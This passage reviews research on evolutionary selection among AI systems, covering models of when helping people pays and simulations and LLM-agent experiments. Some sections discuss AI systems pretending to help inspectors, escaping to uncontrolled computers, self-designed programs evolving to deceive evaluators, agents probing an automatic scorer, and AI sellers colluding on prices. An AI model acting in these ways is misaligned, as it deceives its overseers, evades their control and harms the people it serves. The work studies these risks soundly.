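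Whether natural selection applies to open-weight models is more disputed. Müller and colleagues think that because these models are easy to copy and have a great variety of users, their population looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may train a model to be docile, and others may then select versions that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of medieval farmers who developed different crops without any central plan. He argues that because the users want different things, they are less likely to produce one selfish type.

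His comparison fits better for now, because a person generally decides to download, modify and run each model. But different breeders can favour the same trait. Almost everyone wants an agent that finishes its tasks, and if cutting corners helps with that, the habit could spread through many otherwise different lineages. Open-weight models would also be very hard to control centrally, because their makers cannot take back copies that others have already downloaded.

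Autonomous agents are the most likely to move from one scenario to the other. Most of their evolution still takes place in tests people design, but people are handing over more of the process. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys work in which agents and their environments adapt to each other, and even the rules of evolution can change. *DarwinX* mentions a system whose evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge. Researchers still decide whether to run such a system, but they no longer set every criterion for success.

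Researchers have also reported that some AI systems can copy themselves to other computers without human help. An ecosystem would also require the copies to keep finding computers to run on, differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and spread at different rates because of those differences. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that people still provide what AI systems need to keep running.

If agents did escape, they would start with the traits people had given them. One of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs are not wolves, since they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An escaped population of helpful AI systems might likewise stay helpful for a while. But if helping people used computing time that rival systems spent copying themselves, selection would begin to remove that trait.

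## When would selection among AI systems favour helping people?

An AI system that uses computing time to help people has less left for copying itself, or for earning the money that pays for the copies. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when selection would favour helping anyway. They sort AI systems into lineages, such as the copies of one family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a copy either puts all its resources into replication or uses a fraction c of them for a service to people, such as public health.

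### A benefit that every lineage shares

In 1863 Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao show that dependence alone doesn't lead to kindness. Suppose two lineages are equally common, but only copies in the first use resources to help people, devoting 10% to it. The help makes people richer, so they build more data centres, and both lineages grow 30% faster than they otherwise would. The helpful lineage then multiplies by 1.17 (0.9 × 1.3) each generation and the other by 1.3. After 20 generations the helpful lineage's share has fallen from 50% to about 11%.

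A larger benefit would not change this, because it would multiply both lineages equally. Taylor's model of crowded neighbours had a similar result, since help that also reaches competitors gives the helper no advantage over them.

### Rewards for the systems that helped

Helping can spread if people direct their rewards to the systems that helped. Suppose a reward adds a fraction B to the number of copies a system would normally leave. A helpful copy receives it with probability s, and a copy that didn't help receives it by mistake with probability 1 − s. Lo and Zhao call s the targeting accuracy. It is 1 if people never make mistakes and ½ if they hand out rewards at random. On average, helpful copies gain (2s − 1)B more than the others, so helping pays for itself if

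(2s − 1)B ≥ c

Lo and Zhao define r as 2s − 1, which turns the condition into Hamilton's rule, with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness. Like relatedness, r is the difference between two probabilities, here a helper's chance of getting the reward and a non-helper's. However, an AI system gets its reward from the people it helped, as a tit-for-tat player does from its partner, so it doesn't need relatives to benefit.

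If helping uses 10% of a copy's resources and the reward is worth 20%, people must direct the reward correctly at least 75% of the time for selection to favour helping. At 60% accuracy, the reward would have to be worth 50%.

### Why a lineage can gain by dividing its copies

Selection can favour some helping even if the rewards don't make up for what the helper loses. A simpler model by Brennan and colleagues shows how. Each copy in a lineage chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. All the copies face the same conditions in any one generation. Those that make the rewarded choice leave, say, two copies each, and the others leave none.

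A copy that always does the task succeeds 80% of the time. If 80% of a lineage's copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, an average copy succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose each lineage starts with 1,000 copies and goes through ten generations, eight that reward doing the task and two that reward following the rule, in any order.

| Share of copies doing the task | Average copy's chance of success | Growth when the task is rewarded | Growth when conduct is rewarded | Copies after ten generations |
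|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | × 2.0 | × 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | about 4,400 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.6 | × 0.4 | about 6,900 |
| 50% | 50% | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | 1,000 |

The lineage that always does the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. It has an 11% chance of surviving ten generations, and it would then have about a million copies. This possibility makes its average size larger than the mixed lineage's. But it runs the same risk in every generation, and its chance of lasting 50 generations is about 1 in 70,000. Over a long period, the lineage that matches the environment's 80:20 split almost certainly grows fastest.

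This happens because the copies on the task succeed or fail together. If each copy worked for a different customer, and 80% of customers rewarded the task, then 80% of the copies in a task-only lineage would succeed in every generation. That lineage would grow by a factor of 1.6 per generation, and the mixed one by only 1.36. If the copies face shared conditions in half of the generations and separate ones in the other half, it is best to put about 88% of them on the task.

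The result also depends on the assumption that a wrong choice leaves no copies. By the same mathematics, if a wrong choice left at least a quarter as many copies as a right one, always doing the task would grow fastest even with fully shared risk. Companies could test both assumptions by checking their records for how often a change in rules or public opinion affects every copy of a model at once, and how much business a model keeps after such a change goes against it.

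Even where the assumptions hold, 80% of the favoured lineage's copies put the task before the rule, so the lineage isn't especially well behaved. Selection favours following a rule every time only in situations where people never reward breaking it. If developers choose which agents to copy using a test that scores only the task, selection favours the lineage that always does the task, no matter how badly that lineage would do among people who care about conduct.

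### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao apply this reasoning to helping. In each generation there is a probability p of a shock that affects every copy in a lineage, such as a fault in the weights they share, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. Afterwards, copies need someone to restore them. Helping puts a copy at a slight disadvantage in normal times, but if people mostly restore the copies that helped, it is an advantage after a shock.

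With no other rewards, the share of its copies that the fastest-growing lineage devotes to helping is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r

or zero if this is negative, and 100% if it is above 1. Here a is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The first term compares how often the insurance pays out with what it costs. The second subtracts for restoration that reaches unhelpful copies by mistake, and the third for restoration that the lineage can provide itself.

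Suppose a shock comes in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources.

| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration, relative to people's | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

Even under ideal conditions, only a fifth of the copies help, because shocks are rare and insuring against them takes a lot of resources. Helping disappears once accuracy falls to about 86%, or once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it.

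These figures assume that copies in a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others don't. But copies of one model given similar instructions may well behave similarly. If all the copies act alike, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either helping every time or never helping. By Lo and Zhao's formula, with the same probabilities and perfect targeting, selection then favours helping only if self-restoration is below about 0.6% of people's capacity, rather than below 20%.

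Lo and Zhao say they have no record of events that match their definition of a shock, so p is largely a guess. Developers could start one by noting, for each failure that disabled a whole model family, which models came back, who restored them, and whether the more helpful ones came back sooner.

### Autonomy, dilution and the cost of checking

A lineage can also put resources into its own backups and repairs. Like helping, this sacrifices growth in normal times for protection after a shock, so selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same sacrifice. In the model, the favoured share of helpful copies drops abruptly to zero as soon as backups become the more effective option. This can happen without anything making the systems hostile.

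Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, doubling the AI population halves the help each copy can expect, which doubles a. In the table, this would reduce the share of helpful copies from 4% to zero in a lineage facing 95% accuracy. This dilution applies to help that people have to ration, such as hardware and engineers' time, but not to software patches, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

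People also have to find out which systems helped, and this takes effort. If everyone benefits from helpful AI but only some people check, those who don't check do better than those who do. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited human trait and show that selection eliminates it when the benefits are fully shared. Checking can survive if checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people already check to make AI systems helpful.

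Genetic selection among people is far too slow to matter here, since the model has 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. But companies and governments face the same temptation to rely on other people's checks. They can also pay for checks collectively, which the model leaves out. Societies already do this by funding food inspectors through taxes, so shoppers don't have to test milk themselves.

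Helping may also survive at a level too low to do people much good. If a helpful copy benefits people as much as an unhelpful one harms them, at least about half the copies must help once AI is very abundant, but the share in the table never exceeds a fifth. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of settings, assuming that lineages could not restore themselves. In 2.4% of these combinations, selection favoured enough helping to sustain the human population. When people also gave rewards worth 20% in normal times, the figure rose to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao stress that these are not probabilities of real outcomes, because nobody knows the realistic range of the settings. Still, the comparison suggests that regular rewards for good service do more than a promise of rescue after a rare disaster.

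### When penalties favour pretending

While people still control which systems get copied, as in the breeder scenario, they can also penalise systems that don't help. Lo and Zhao give an example in which inspectors misjudge 10% of systems. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and escaping to computers outside human control reduces it by 20%. A system that pretends or escapes avoids the penalty altogether.

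| Penalty for a system judged unhelpful | Growth of unhelpful systems | Growth of helpful systems | Growth of pretenders | Growth of escapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helpful systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, the penalty is too weak to offset the disadvantage of helping. Heavier penalties favour pretenders, because inspectors sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake and each mistake then does more harm. A harsh penalty would do no damage if inspectors made no errors and pretending, before any penalty, was a greater disadvantage than helping.

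If people later lose control of copying, the advantage they gave helpful systems disappears. If helping reduces a system's rate of copying by 5% and people don't direct their support to the systems that help them, a fully helpful lineage shrinks to about 8% of its former size relative to an unhelpful one over 50 AI generations. Temporary control could still give people time to set up lasting rewards for helping.

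### Systems that design their successors

Lo and Zhao assume that copies inherit their lineage's behaviour, but an AI system that designs its successor might produce something very different from itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this as a branching tree of programs. Each program determines what its successors are like, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give them.

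Average fitness need not rise in this model, and can even fall towards zero. Selection acts only on the programs that exist, and a program may design a successor worse than itself. A program's long-run success therefore depends on its whole line of descent. Suppose one program earns enough computing power for three successors, but each of its descendants earns enough for only one. Another program earns enough for two, and so do all its descendants. In the third generation, the first program has three descendants and the second has eight.

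Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and at least a fixed fraction of every program's successors are exact copies that will only ever copy themselves. These copies preserve each success even if the program's other successors are worse. Developers could do something similar by always keeping some unchanged copies of each version running.

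But high fitness is good for people only if people reward the right things. Suppose a program can earn up to 10 units of computing power by being useful and up to 3 more by deceiving its human evaluators. Under Harris's conditions, the population approaches the maximum of 13 units per program, so its programs end up as useful and as deceptive as they can be. The proof assumes that the rewards for usefulness and deception add together, and that skill at one neither helps nor hinders the other. If evaluators caught most deceivers and cut off their computing power, deception would no longer add to fitness and the result would not follow.

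Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgement. He accepts that systems might still exploit flaws in the scoring, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people. This seems a modest improvement. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to understand an automatic scorer. Much of what people want from AI, such as honest advice, has no automatic score. Lo and Zhao's mechanism also requires someone to judge which systems really helped.

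Developers could look for this kind of selection by tracking several rounds of self-designed systems and comparing evaluators' ratings with results that nobody could fake, such as whether the advice turned out well a year later. If the ratings kept rising while those results stayed flat, deception would be one likely explanation.

### What happens when tests stay the same

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines selection through testing. The simulated "models" are only collections of numbers. Each has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one value for how well it scores on a test of good behaviour and another for how much good it really does. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models with higher scores leave more copies.

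If the two values are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive before selection, and selection raised this share to about 35%. If the two match perfectly, no belief can be deceptive. Between these extremes, the result depended mainly on how closely scores tracked real value, and much less on how strongly the simulation selected for high scores.

Another version drew beliefs from three clusters, which Eicher calls benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Selection may account for only part of this increase, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster could also score well and do harm.

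Eicher then tried changing the tests over time. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs slightly lowered the models' average real value. Making scores track real value more closely reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the models' scores. When Eicher combined both changes with random mutation, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and real value rose, while scores stayed about the same. He did not try the three changes in pairs, so it is unclear from the simulation whether all three are necessary.

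The improvement also depends on the program strengthening the link between scores and real value for Eicher's evaluators. Human evaluators would have to discover how to strengthen it themselves, which is hard in practice. The simulation is still a good reason not to use the same test for many generations of models. Developers could compare each generation's test scores with how its models later behaved in use, and check whether the correlation weakens over time.

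### Selection among language-model agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) selected among real language-model agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They set up populations of 20 agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units, whether or not the answer was right. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded version of that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

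In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. They came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. This market didn't penalise correct answers, but agents that wrote less also did less working, so accuracy fell along with length, much as the wolves' ears grew along with their legs.

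A third set of populations had no payments, and the researchers chose at random which agents to replace and which to copy. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but rewording may itself tend to produce prompts that encourage careful work. If so, selection caused only part of the rise to 94%. Selection must have caused the fall to 10%, since accuracy rose when agents were chosen at random.

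The second market resembles Lo and Zhao's case of untargeted rewards. Right and wrong answers earned the same payment, but good answers cost more to produce, so good answers became rare. The agents didn't know how the market paid them and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. But the experiment selected for success in a market, and its agents had no opportunity to help one another.

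Other experiments have selected for cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give up resources to benefit others. In each of ten generations, the top half survived and advised newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no control group without selection, so the changes may have come from how each model rewrote its strategies.

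Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four recent models write strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 strategies with each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). A simulation then repeatedly replaced players in a population of 12 with copies of others, favouring those with high scores, until only one attitude remained. The simulation ran 500 times for each combination of model and prompt style.

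When the three attitudes started out equally common, cooperation won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations, and neutral strategies narrowly won most often in the other two. Aggression won between 2% and 27% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Cooperation did better than aggression because cooperative strategies scored well against one another. Those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged almost 3 points a round when they met, while aggressive ones averaged 1 against one another and 1.9 against cooperative ones. The cooperative strategies mostly stopped helping a partner that didn't help them, which is much how Lo and Zhao want people to direct their help.

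Aggression did better when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong at random, winning between 52% and 77% of the time. A group that makes up two-thirds of the population would win 67% of the time by chance, and aggression did better than that in only three of the 12 combinations. Random errors had therefore mostly removed the advantage of cooperation, presumably because players punished partners for mistakes.

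Larger populations may behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar mentions work by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulated hunter-gatherer society in which agents that helped everyone or returned favours had the most stable success across 20 runs, and selfish agents did badly. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing in which selfish people fare badly, so some of this result may come from that training rather than from selection.

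In all these experiments on cooperation, agents helped other agents rather than people, and that kind of cooperation can work against people. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI sellers learned to coordinate their prices at the buyers' expense.

A modified version of their arithmetic market could test Lo and Zhao's threshold. Suppose careful work for customers costs an agent 50 units, and an imperfect inspector hands out bonuses of 100 units. Careful work should spread if the inspector is right more than 75% of the time and decline if he is right less often. The researchers could then add more agents while keeping total bonus money fixed, to see whether careful work disappears as each agent's expected bonus shrinks.
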